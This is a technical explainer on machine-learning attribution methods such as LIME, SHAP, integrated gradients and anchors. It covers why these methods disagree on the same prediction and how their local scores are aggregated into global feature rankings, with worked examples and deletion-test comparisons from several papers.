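# Combining Local Explanations into Global Ones, and Why Explainers Disagree

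## Scoring the inputs behind one prediction

A trained machine-learning model is a function that turns inputs into a prediction. Its features are the inputs that an explanation can score, such as the columns of a table, the words of a review, or the patches of an image. A short decision tree needs no explanation because a person can follow its branches. Nobody can do that for a deep neural network or an ensemble of several hundred trees, so researchers have written explainers, which are methods that explain a trained model's output without changing the model. Researchers call these explanations post hoc, meaning "after the fact".

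A local explanation concerns a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts that a patient has flu. The explainer returns a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Each weight is an attribution score, whose sign gives the direction of the feature's effect and whose size gives its strength.

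A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or input space. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, produced both local and global explanations for classifiers that separate people who have had a heart attack from those who have not, using ten features of 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank. They showed the scores behind the prediction for a single participant and ranked the ten features for each model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal globally and hardly at all in a given case, or the reverse. Many global explanations are averages or selections of local ones, and explainers often give conflicting scores for the same prediction, so it is important to be exact about what each explainer computes.

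### Masking and the baseline

One way to measure a feature's contribution to a prediction is to remove the feature and see what changes. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so an explainer has to simulate the feature's absence, a step called masking. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 existing methods that work by removing features. Each method is defined by three choices: how it masks a feature, which quantity it measures (usually the prediction, sometimes the model's error), and how it summarizes each feature's influence.

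Write $x$ for the input, $d$ for the number of features, and $S$ for the set of features that stay present; $\bar S$ is the rest. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. For a classifier, the output $f$ is usually the score or probability of one class. The simplest definition of $v(S)$ gives every absent feature its value in a fixed reference input, the baseline $x'$:

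$$v(S) = f(x_S,\; x'_{\bar S})$$

Marginal masking draws the absent values from the dataset with no regard to the values that stay, and averages the output over many draws:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\; X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Conditional masking draws the absent values only from cases that agree with the values that stay:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Suppose the features are age and height, the patient is three years old, and the explainer masks height. Marginal masking pairs an age of three with the heights of adults. Conditional masking uses only the heights of three-year-olds, which keeps the inputs realistic but requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. The two definitions are equivalent when the features are independent.

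A fixed baseline needs a value that stands for "nothing there", and the right value depends on the data. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero. For an image classifier, they use a black image. For text, they set the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network) to zero. No actual word has an all-zero embedding, but unimportant words tend to end up with small embeddings after training, so zero is the natural limit.

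With masking in hand, the most direct explainer is the removal of one feature. It masks feature $i$, leaves the others alone, and records the drop in output:

$$\text{removal}_i = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all except } i)$$

Researchers who work with images call this occlusion and usually remove a patch of pixels at a time. The method needs only one extra run of the model per feature if the baseline is fixed.

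### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, repeatedly masks several features at once and fits a linear function to the resulting predictions.

1. Recode the input as a string of ones, with one digit for each word or image patch. A zero will mean that the word or patch is absent.
2. Make many perturbed copies $z'$ by turning a random subset of the ones into zeros.
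3. Translate each copy back into a real input $z$, such as a text without the masked words or an image with the masked patches greyed out, and run the model on it.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear function $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$ to the model's outputs. The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of feature $i$.

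The fit minimises a weighted squared error plus a penalty $\Omega$ on long explanations:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

In the original version, the penalty is a hard limit of $K$ features. LIME first selects $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The linear function only has to match the model near $x$, and the kernel width $\sigma$ determines what counts as near. With a small $\sigma$, copies that lack most of the input hardly affect the fit.

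LIME masks features differently depending on the type of data. In a table, it replaces a masked value with a random draw from the other categories or, for numbers, from a different interval of the column. Covert and colleagues observe that the replacement therefore still depends on the original value, so by their definition LIME does not fully remove the feature.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In explanation the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Start with every feature masked and reveal them one at a time in some order. Credit each feature with the change in output at the moment it appears. The credit depends on the order, so take the average over all possible orders. If one groups the orders by the set $S$ of features that come before $i$, the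 average becomes

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is what $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$ in a random order. The scores always add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the prediction minus the output with everything masked.

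Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula. They considered all explanations of the form $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$, a constant plus one score for each feature present, which LIME also uses. They required three properties. The constant and the scores must add up to the prediction. A feature that is missing from the input must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. Given a choice of $v$, only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

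The theorem leaves the choice of $v$ open. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional masking, which is hard to compute, and then allowed an approximation that treats the features as independent. That approximation is marginal masking, which most SHAP users get by default.

Exact Shapley values need the output for every subset of features, and twenty features already have more than a million subsets. KernelSHAP is the usual estimator for an arbitrary model. It samples masks, runs the model on them and fits the same kind of linear function as LIME, with no length penalty and with one particular weight for a mask that keeps $|z'|$ of the $d$ features:

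$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with all masks included, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. The weight formula is infinite for the masks that keep everything or nothing, so KernelSHAP instead requires that $\phi_0$ equal the output with everything masked and that $\phi_0$ plus the scores equal the prediction. Among the remaining masks, those that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features get the largest weights, whereas LIME's weight falls with distance from the original input. For ensembles of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values faster.

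### Gradients

If a model is differentiable, as neural networks are at almost every input, an explainer can use its derivatives. The gradient score $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes. It requires no baseline or masking. It measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the feature, but not how much of the output the feature's current value accounts for.

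Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, turns the rate into a contribution. For a linear model $\sum_i w_i x_i$, it returns the feature's term in the sum, $w_i x_i$. But a feature whose value is zero always scores zero. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the explanation can never highlight the ball.

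Gradients of image classifiers also fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the fluctuation away. It adds random noise to the input $n$ times and takes the mean of the gradients:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

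In Smilkov and colleagues' image experiments, a noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 copies changed little. This formula keeps the sign of each score, but Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with the absolute value of each gradient, which discards the sign and can change the relative sizes of the scores. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on photographs, perhaps because the same ball produces a positive gradient on a dark background and a negative one on a bright one.

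A gradient at the input can miss a feature altogether. Take $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although setting $x$ back to 0 would wipe out the whole output. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced with this example in view, collects the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

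$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral within 5 per cent, and they recommend comparing the total score with the difference in output to check whether more steps are needed.

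These formulas are closely related. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) derives eight explainers, including all the gradient methods above, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, as linear approximations of the model. They differ in the neighbourhood they cover and the error they minimise. SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient as its noise shrinks to zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline becomes gradient times input if the average covers only the end of the line nearest the input.

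### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced scores with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions on the input that, when met, almost always keeps the prediction the same however the rest of the input varies. In their standard example, a sentiment model rates the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". The model will very probably predict positive when both words are present, but the rule does not apply if either is missing.

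Let $D$ be a distribution of perturbed versions $z$ of the input, and $D(z|A)$ the same distribution restricted to versions that satisfy the conditions $A$. The precision of $A$ is the share of these restricted versions that receive the same prediction as the original. The set $A$ is an anchor if it holds for $x$ and

$$\text{precision}(A) = P_{z\sim D(\cdot|A)}\big(f(z) = f(x)\big) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the user sets, 0.95 in most of the examples. Coverage is the share of unrestricted versions drawn from $D$ that satisfy $A$. Among all sets of conditions that pass the threshold, the aim is to find the one with the greatest coverage.

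The number of possible sets grows exponentially, so the algorithm builds a set one condition at a time. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to everything, and tries each condition on its own. It keeps the one with the highest estimated precision, tries adding each of the remaining conditions, and repeats this until precision passes the threshold. Each estimate requires running the model, and the algorithm uses these runs mainly to distinguish between the leading candidates. The final rule has a precision of at least $\tau$, with a confidence level that the user also chooses.

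Anchors needs its own form of masking, since $D$ determines how the rest of the input varies. For text, the original method replaces the words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For tables, it fixes the columns in the rule and samples the rest of the row as a whole from a validation dataset. On census data, one anchor for a prediction of low income is "no capital gain or loss, and never married."

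### One prediction, scored each way

Let the model be $f = 2a + b + ab$. Its prediction at the input $a = b = 1$ is 4, and its output at the baseline $a = b = 0$ is 0. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's output into independent effects, which a feature has by itself, and interactions, which arise only from several features together. Here $a$ has an independent effect of 2 and $b$ has one of 1. The product $ab$ is an interaction worth 1, and explainers differ in how much of it they credit to each feature.

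Computing the Shapley values requires four outputs: 0 with both features masked, 2 with $a$ alone, 1 with $b$ alone and 4 with both. Feature $a$ adds 2 if it comes first and $4 - 1 = 3$ if it comes second, so its score is the average, 2.5. Likewise, $b$ adds 1 or 2 and scores 1.5. The interaction of 1 goes entirely to whichever feature comes second, and each comes second in half of the orders. KernelSHAP gives the same scores because they must total 4 and its two single-feature masks have equal weight, so least squares splits the 1 left over from the single-feature outputs evenly.

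The gradient of $f$ is $2 + b$ with respect to $a$ and $1 + a$ with respect to $b$. Integrated gradients averages these along the line $a = b = t$. The mean of $2 + t$ for $t$ between 0 and 1 is 2.5, and the mean of $1 + t$ is 1.5. Gradient times input uses only the gradients at the end of the line, which are 3 and 2. Removal also gives 3 and 2, because setting either feature to zero removes the interaction as well as the feature's own effect.

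| Explainer | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum | Where the interaction went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | half to each feature |
| Integrated gradients | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | half to each feature |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 5 | all of it to each feature |
| Removal of one feature | 3 | 2 | 5 | all of it to each feature |

The sum of 5 exceeds the prediction by exactly the interaction, which enters twice.

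LIME can give either pair of scores, or anything between them, depending on the width of its kernel. Suppose it fits all four masked versions of the input, with no limit on explanation length. An exponential kernel can give the full input weight 1, each version with one feature masked weight $q$, and the version with both masked weight $q^2$. The least-squares solution then adds $1/(1+q)$ of the interaction to each feature's score. With a very wide kernel, $q$ is close to 1 and the scores are close to 2.5 and 1.5. As the kernel narrows, $q$ approaches 0 and the scores approach 3 and 2.

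The pairs in the table match because $f$ is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. For other functions, the paired scores can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show that for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. For the flat function in the previous example, removal gives 1 and gradient times input gives 0.

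With more features, how a method handles an interaction can change how it ranks them. Deng and colleagues use a toy scene classifier, $3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$, where 1 means an object is present. With all three present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book $3\tfrac{2}{3}$ and the desk and lamp $\tfrac{2}{3}$ each, while removal gives 5, 2 and 2. If the scene also has a chair with an independent effect of 1, the Shapley value ranks the chair above the desk, but removal ranks it below.

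Changing the masking changes the scores even when the explainer stays the same. With the baseline $a = 1$, $b = 0$, both the Shapley value and integrated gradients give $a$ a score of 0 and $b$ a score of 2. The input and the baseline no longer differ in $a$, so $b$ accounts for the entire change in output from 2 to 4. Sarpong and Commey make the same comparison for a function that is just the product of two features, and call each answer valid relative to its baseline.

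The fixed baseline can be replaced with a dataset in which $a$ and $b$ are always equal, both 0 in half of the cases and both 1 in the other half. The average output is then 2, and the scores must add up to 2, the difference between the prediction and that average. Marginal masking gives Shapley values of 1.25 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$, but to compute them the explainer runs the model on $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and on $a = 0$, $b = 1$, combinations that never occur in the data. Conditional masking gives each feature a score of 1. Because knowing either feature is enough to know the other, the one revealed first accounts for the full difference of 2, and the Shapley value averages over the two orders.

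Anchors explains class predictions, so we call the output "high" when $f$ is at least 2, and let each free feature be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The condition $a = 1$ is then an anchor with a precision of 1 and a coverage of ½, since the output is at least 2 for either value of $b$. The condition $b = 1$ has a precision of only ½. If the cut-off rises to 3, neither condition is enough alone. The anchor becomes "$a = 1$ and $b = 1$", which has a coverage of ¼ and doesn't divide credit between the two features.

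## Turning many local scores into one global impact score

An explainer's scores for all the predictions in a dataset form a grid with one row per input and one column per feature. $W_{ij}$ is the score of feature $j$ on input $i$, and $n$ is the number of inputs. An aggregation function turns each column into a single number, the feature's global impact score.

Combining local scores into a global one only works if a feature is the same thing across inputs. Age is the same column in every row of a patient table. A word appears in some documents and not in others, and a patch of one photograph has no counterpart in the next. When Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a global score for LIME, they gave a formula for text only. For images, they suggested scoring something comparable across pictures, such as the colour histograms of the patches.

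### Averaging absolute values

The usual global score for SHAP is the mean absolute value:

$$I_j^{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |W_{ij}|$$

Ranking features by magnitude assumes that the more a feature moves the typical prediction, in either direction, the more it matters. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) describes this kind of ranking as still the common format for global SHAP reports.

Software for tree ensembles also offers three older measures. Gain adds up the reduction in error from every split on a feature. Split count is the number of those splits. Permutation shuffles a feature's values in the test set and records how much the model's error grows. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) compared all three with the mean absolute SHAP value in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, using a toy tree with two inputs, fever and cough. The output is 90 with both symptoms,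 10 with cough alone and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations are equally common. Cough matters more because it raises the output by itself and fever does not. The mean absolute SHAP value is 25 for cough and 20 for fever. Gain reverses the order, with 625 for cough and 800 for fever, because the tree splits on cough first and the larger reduction in error comes at the later split on fever. Of the three older measures, only permutation ranks cough above fever.

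The mean does not distinguish a small effect on everybody from a large effect on a few people. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) therefore plots one dot per person beside the ranking. In its model of mortality risk, many medical tests with a low global score mattered a great deal for particular people. It is also not obvious that a feature can be dropped because its mean is low, a problem that *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) addresses.

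One can also average first and take the absolute value afterwards:

$$I_j^{\text{avg}} = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}\right|$$

A feature that scores $+1$ on half of the inputs and $-1$ on the other half gets 1 from the first formula and 0 from the second. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both to decide which parts of a recording a classifier can do without. The first picks out the most active features, while the second gives lower scores to features whose role varies across the dataset, which the paper treats as uncertain. The second formula needs some care with SHAP, because for a linear model with marginal masking, a feature's score is its weight times its value minus the dataset average. Over that same dataset, the scores cancel exactly and every feature gets zero.

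### Scores for words

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues used the square root of the summed scores:

$$I_j^{\text{LIME}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |W_{ij}|}$$

They thought a feature that helps explain many different predictions should score higher. They needed the score to choose which explanations to show a user. The square root doesn't affect how words rank, because it preserves the order of the sums.

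van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, spelled out two assumptions behind this formula. One is that a higher local score means a larger effect on the model, even when the scores come from different inputs. That is doubtful for LIME, because the size of its weights depends on how many features share the explanation and on the value of the prediction. They left this assumption in place. The other is that features that occur more often matter more. In text this pushes up words such as "the" and "and", whose small scores add up over thousands of documents.

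Their first alternative divides the sum by the number of inputs in which the feature has a nonzero score:

$$I_j^{\text{occ}} = \frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{|\{i : W_{ij} \neq 0\}|}$$

Averaging a feature's scores over its occurrences removes the advantage of frequent features, but it assumes that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that determines the prediction in posts about hockey but has no effect elsewhere gets a low average. If every feature in a table has a nonzero score on every row, the denominators all equal $n$, so the sum, its square root and the average give the same ranking. The choice between them matters for sparse features such as words.

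Their second alternative, the homogeneity weight, measures whether a word's influence is concentrated in one class. Let $S_c$ be the inputs that the model assigns to class $c$. The word's importance within each class, as a share of the total over classes, is

$$p_{cj} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_c}|W_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_{c'}}|W_{ij}|}}$$

The Shannon entropy of these shares, $H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$, is zero if all of the influence lies in one class and largest if it is spread evenly. The final score scales the LIME importance down as the entropy rises:

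$$I_j^{H} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j^{\text{LIME}}$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the extremes over all features. Suppose there are two classes, the entropies cover the full possible range, and a word's absolute scores total 9 in one class and 1 in the other. The square roots are 3 and 1, the shares are ¾ and ¼, and the weight comes to about 0.19. The word's importance falls from 3.16 to 0.60. Here the square root does make a difference. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 would have given a weight of 0.53.

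Entropy alone would be a poor score because a word that occurs once has zero entropy and would tie with the most distinctive words in the corpus. Multiplying by the LIME importance keeps the scores of such words low. The combined score still relies on the assumption that an important feature points to one class.

### Separating anchors from noise

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2024) aggregated anchors rather than LIME weights in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. They used a probabilistic score meant to reduce the bias towards frequent words with little impact. Anchors for text are generally sets of words, as in the analysis of the method in *A Sea of Words* (2022), but Mor and colleagues tested every word of every document separately. A word counts as an anchor at its position if it passes the precision threshold by itself.

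For a class $c$, let $A^+(w)$ be the number of times the word $w$ is an anchor in documents that the model assigns to $c$, and $A^-(w)$ the number of times $w$ occurs in those documents without being an anchor. The LIME importance becomes $\sqrt{A^+(w)}$, and the average per occurrence becomes $A^+(w)/(A^+(w)+A^-(w))$.

The anchor test produces false alarms. If a document's prediction survives most perturbations anyway, for instance, almost any word in it will pass. Mor and colleagues modelled these errors by imagining that each document arises at random, one position at a time:

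1. At a position that is not an anchor, draw a word from a background distribution $p$.
2. At an anchor position, draw a word from a second distribution $q$ with probability $\alpha$. This is the case of a true anchor.
3. With the remaining probability $1-\alpha$, the anchor is a false alarm, and the word comes from $p$ after all.

The score of a word is its probability under $q$, and the task is to find the $p$ and $q$ that make the actual documents most probable. The logarithm of that probability is

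$$\sum_w A^+(w)\log\big[\alpha q(w) + (1-\alpha)p(w)\big] + A^-(w)\log p(w)$$

The bracket is the share of anchor positions that $w$ should fill according to the model. The sum is largest when this share and $p(w)$ both match the observed frequencies. So $p(w)$ is the word's share of all non-anchor occurrences, and solving the bracket for $q$ gives

$$\tilde q(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}$$

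The score is the word's share of the anchors minus the part that false alarms would explain, rescaled. The result can be negative, so Mor and colleagues apply a standard smoothing step that makes the values usable as probabilities without changing their order. The user chooses $\alpha$, which the documents do not determine. The experiments used 0.5, which amounts to assuming that half of all anchors are false alarms.

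### Three words, ranked three ways

Suppose that one class has 1,000 anchor occurrences and 99,000 non-anchor occurrences in all. Three of its words have the following counts, with $\alpha = 0.5$:

| Word | Anchor | Not anchor | Square root | Average | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 30 | 5,970 | **5.48** | 0.005 | −0.0003 |
| broke | 20 | 20 | 4.47 | 0.5 | **0.0398** |
| narrower | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1.0** | 0.002 |

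Each formula ranks a different word first. The square root depends only on the number of anchors, so it ranks "the" first because "the" has the most, even though it is an anchor in just one of every 200 occurrences. The average gives "narrower" the highest possible score based on a single occurrence.

For the probabilistic score, half of the 1,000 anchors are false alarms that follow the background distribution. "The" makes up 6 per cent of the background, so about 30 of the 500 false alarms should be "the". It has 30 anchors, so the correction removes them all. "Broke" is rare in the background, so almost all of its anchors count. "Narrower" loses nothing either, but its score is low because it has only one anchor in the thousand.

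The result depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ there are no false alarms to subtract, and the score orders words exactly as the square root does. In this example, "the" overtakes "broke" once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.83. If no word is an anchor in more than one class, the homogeneity weight is the same for all three words, so it also leaves them in the order of the square root. Mor and colleagues found that anchors commonly appeared in at most one class, so the entropy was very low for most words.

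The lists from real data look much like the example. In non-spam Amazon reviews of toys, the average ranked "narrower", "tipping", "expanding" and "mouths" highly. The square root's top ten included "disappointment", "broke" and "small", but also "the", "to", "this" and "was". The probabilistic score's list kept "disappointment", "broke" and "small", but had "would", "waste", "only" and "price" in place of the function words. A list of stop words would remove "the" from any ranking, but some uninformative words are specific to a corpus. In tweets about the coronavirus, the square root ranked "corona" among the top 20 words for the positive class, while the probabilistic score ranked it about 750th.

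### Deleting the highest-ranked words

Lists like these are easy to misjudge by eye because a model may well rely on words that look meaningless to a person. Both groups therefore ran a deletion test, which removes features in rank order and records how far the model's probability for its predicted class falls. The measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which researchers first used to test the ranking from a single local explanation. If the probability starts at 0.9, falls to 0.6 after one removal and to 0.5 after two, the drops are 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and the AOPC is their average, 0.23.

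For a global ranking, van der Linden and colleagues remove from each document the $K$ words of that document that stand highest in the ranking:

$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{K+1}\,\operatorname*{avg}_{x}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the document without its $k$ highest-ranked words, and $f$ is the probability of the class predicted for the whole document. If the ranking is good, the curve should rise steeply at first and stay high as $K$ grows.

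The test used two neural networks. One was a recurrent network that classified 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp as positive or negative, with an accuracy of 0.85. The other was a convolutional network that sorted roughly 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with an accuracy of around 0.75. The local scores came from LIME, and the baseline was removing random words, averaged over five runs. On both tasks, LIME's square-root importance did only slightly better than the baseline, and its curve was no steeper at the start. The average and the homogeneity-weighted score did clearly better. The average was slightly ahead on the two-class task, while the homogeneity-weighted score had the steeper curve on the 20 topics. This fits the reasoning behind the homogeneity weight, since a word can have high scores in one topic and low scores in the other nineteen.

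Mor and colleagues changed the test. They take the top $k$ words for a class and remove only those, so a document that contains none of them stays as it is:

$$\text{AOPC}^k = \frac{1}{k+1}\,\operatorname*{avg}_{d \in S_c}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat f(d,c) - \hat f(d^{\,i},c)\right)$$

where $\hat f(d,c)$ is the probability of class $c$ for document $d$, and $d^{\,i}$ is the document without any occurrence of the first $i$ words. They used $k = 20$ and four datasets: two collections of tweets labelled by sentiment and two of Amazon reviews labelled as spam or not, all with at most 200 characters per text. The main classifier was DeBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2020, and they repeated the experiments with the older BERT and with logistic regression.

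This time the average was the worst of the aggregation functions. The probabilistic score had the steepest start throughout, but the square root and the homogeneity weight performed similarly, so on this test the probabilistic score barely beat the formula it was meant to replace. The results for BERT and logistic regression followed the same pattern.

The two papers reach opposite conclusions about the square root and the average, probably largely because their tests differ. Van der Linden and colleagues delete the highest-ranked words from every document. If the ranking starts with "the" and "and", the first deletions remove those words from nearly every document and change little. A rare word high in the ranking does no harm, because it only counts in the documents that contain it. In the test by Mor and colleagues, a list of 20 rare words leaves almost every document unchanged and scores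 close to zero, while including "the" wastes only one place in a list that still contains "not" and "disappointment". The explainers and models also differed, and neither group ran both tests on the same scores.

Mor and colleagues prefer their score because of the word lists it produces, and they concede that the deletion test does not capture this advantage. Judging the lists by eye has some value for someone who wants to read them, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement.

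### Adding a word instead

They also tried adding top words instead of deleting them. They wrote short sentences around some of these words, appended each sentence to every document of the opposite class, and measured the model's accuracy again. Then they repeated the test, replacing the top word with a substitute that should hardly affect the correct label. Adding "I was a bit disappointed with this game's performance" to spam reviews of toys lowered accuracy by 32 per cent. With "unsatisfied" in place of "disappointed", the drop was 2 per cent.

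The published table's heading is "Drop (%)", but its caption describes the figures as average accuracy before and after the change. The heading must be right, because the text compares two drops, and another sentence added to the same reviews has the figures 60 and 8. If the first figure were the accuracy before the change, it would have to be the same for both sentences.

Across all eight sentences, the top word lowered accuracy by 32 to 62 per cent and the substitute by 0 to 8 per cent. Differences this large make it hard to dismiss the top words as artefacts of the explainer. But the researchers picked the sentences and substitutes by hand, and some pairs are not close in meaning, such as "love" and "animals" as the theme of a game. They also did not test the top words from the other rankings. "Hand", which lowered accuracy by 44 per cent in a sentence about sanitizers, is also first on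 the square root's list.

### The cost of scoring every word

Each anchor test takes many runs of the classifier, and a global score needs a test for every word of every document. Generating the perturbed documents adds more computation, because a second language model, DistilBERT, fills in the masked words. When Mor and colleagues ran the public Anchors code on 10,000 documents, it took almost two days. Better code cut this to just over an hour, which is still too slow for exploring a model interactively.

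Their further savings come from the fact that the user only wants the top $k$ words:

- **Early stopping.** The algorithm keeps a running top-$k$ list, computed from the documents processed so far, and the user can stop whenever the list looks good enough. It starts with the documents that the model classifies most confidently, although other orders gave similar results.
- **Candidate filtering.** Before testing a word, the algorithm computes the score the word would have if every remaining occurrence were an anchor. If even that would not get it onto the list, it skips the test. This saves 30 to 40 per cent of the running time.
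- **Looser sampling.** DistilBERT chooses each replacement from the 50 likeliest words instead of 500. The anchor test accepts a lower level of confidence, and the precision threshold falls for words that have often been anchors before.

They also drop stop words and words that occur fewer than five times. Altogether, the method runs up to 30 times faster, taking minutes instead of hours on a server with eight graphics processors. In one case, the list available after a few seconds did better on the deletion test than the finished lists from the sum and the average, which took ten minutes.

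Among the looser settings, choosing from fewer replacement words consistently improved the deletion score, and a lower confidence level usually did too, presumably because errors in individual tests average out over thousands of tests. Lowering the precision threshold reduced quality the most. When all the changes were combined, the score generally fell somewhat, and the faster lists shared around 80 per cent of their words with those from the full computation.

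### Language models since 2025

All of these comparisons use text classifiers from 2020 or earlier. Later studies have applied some of the formulas to newer models but have not compared the formulas again.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) reuse the probabilistic score most directly, in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*. Their detector, built on the small language model DistilGPT2, classifies a customer in a chat as a person or a machine. The local scores come from a variant of SHAP. Yuan and colleagues counted a word as an "anchor" for the machine class if its score was positive and for the human class if it was negative, and then applied the probabilistic score. One list for the whole dataset explained little about any given message, so they made a separate list for each dialogue act, meaning what a message does, such as stating the area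 in which the customer wants a hotel. For a new message, the system looks up the lists for its acts and adds the scores. On the deletion test of Mor and colleagues, the lists by dialogue act did better than the single global list for both datasets and both classes. The lists by dialogue act also did better when a log-odds measure of word use replaced the probabilistic score, so the gain comes from the grouping.

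Explaining larger models takes even more computation. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) prompted four open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to estimate the probability of bankruptcy, loan repayment or the expiry of a financial licence from a row of data. They used a SHAP estimator that reveals the features in four random orders and fills in the masked values from five background rows. For the loan data, which has 21 features, this takes about $4 \times 22 \times 5 = 440$ calls to the model per row, while they estimate that KernelSHAP would take about 2,200. They explained 250 rows per dataset, so the loan data required about 110,000 calls per model.

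They then compared each language model's ranking of features with that of LightGBM, a conventional tree ensemble trained on the task. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. But the language models were weak classifiers, with an average ROC-AUC between 0.53 and 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5. They predicted so much worse than LightGBM that it would be surprising if they relied on the same features. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a loan model and treats a mismatch as a reason for caution about deploying the model.

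AlMarri and colleagues also needed a global direction for each feature, which the mean absolute value discards. They correlated each feature's values with its SHAP values over the dataset and classed the effect as positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1 and neutral otherwise. They asked four models which way each feature would push the prediction. The best model's answers matched the SHAP-based classification for 57 per cent of features on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing.

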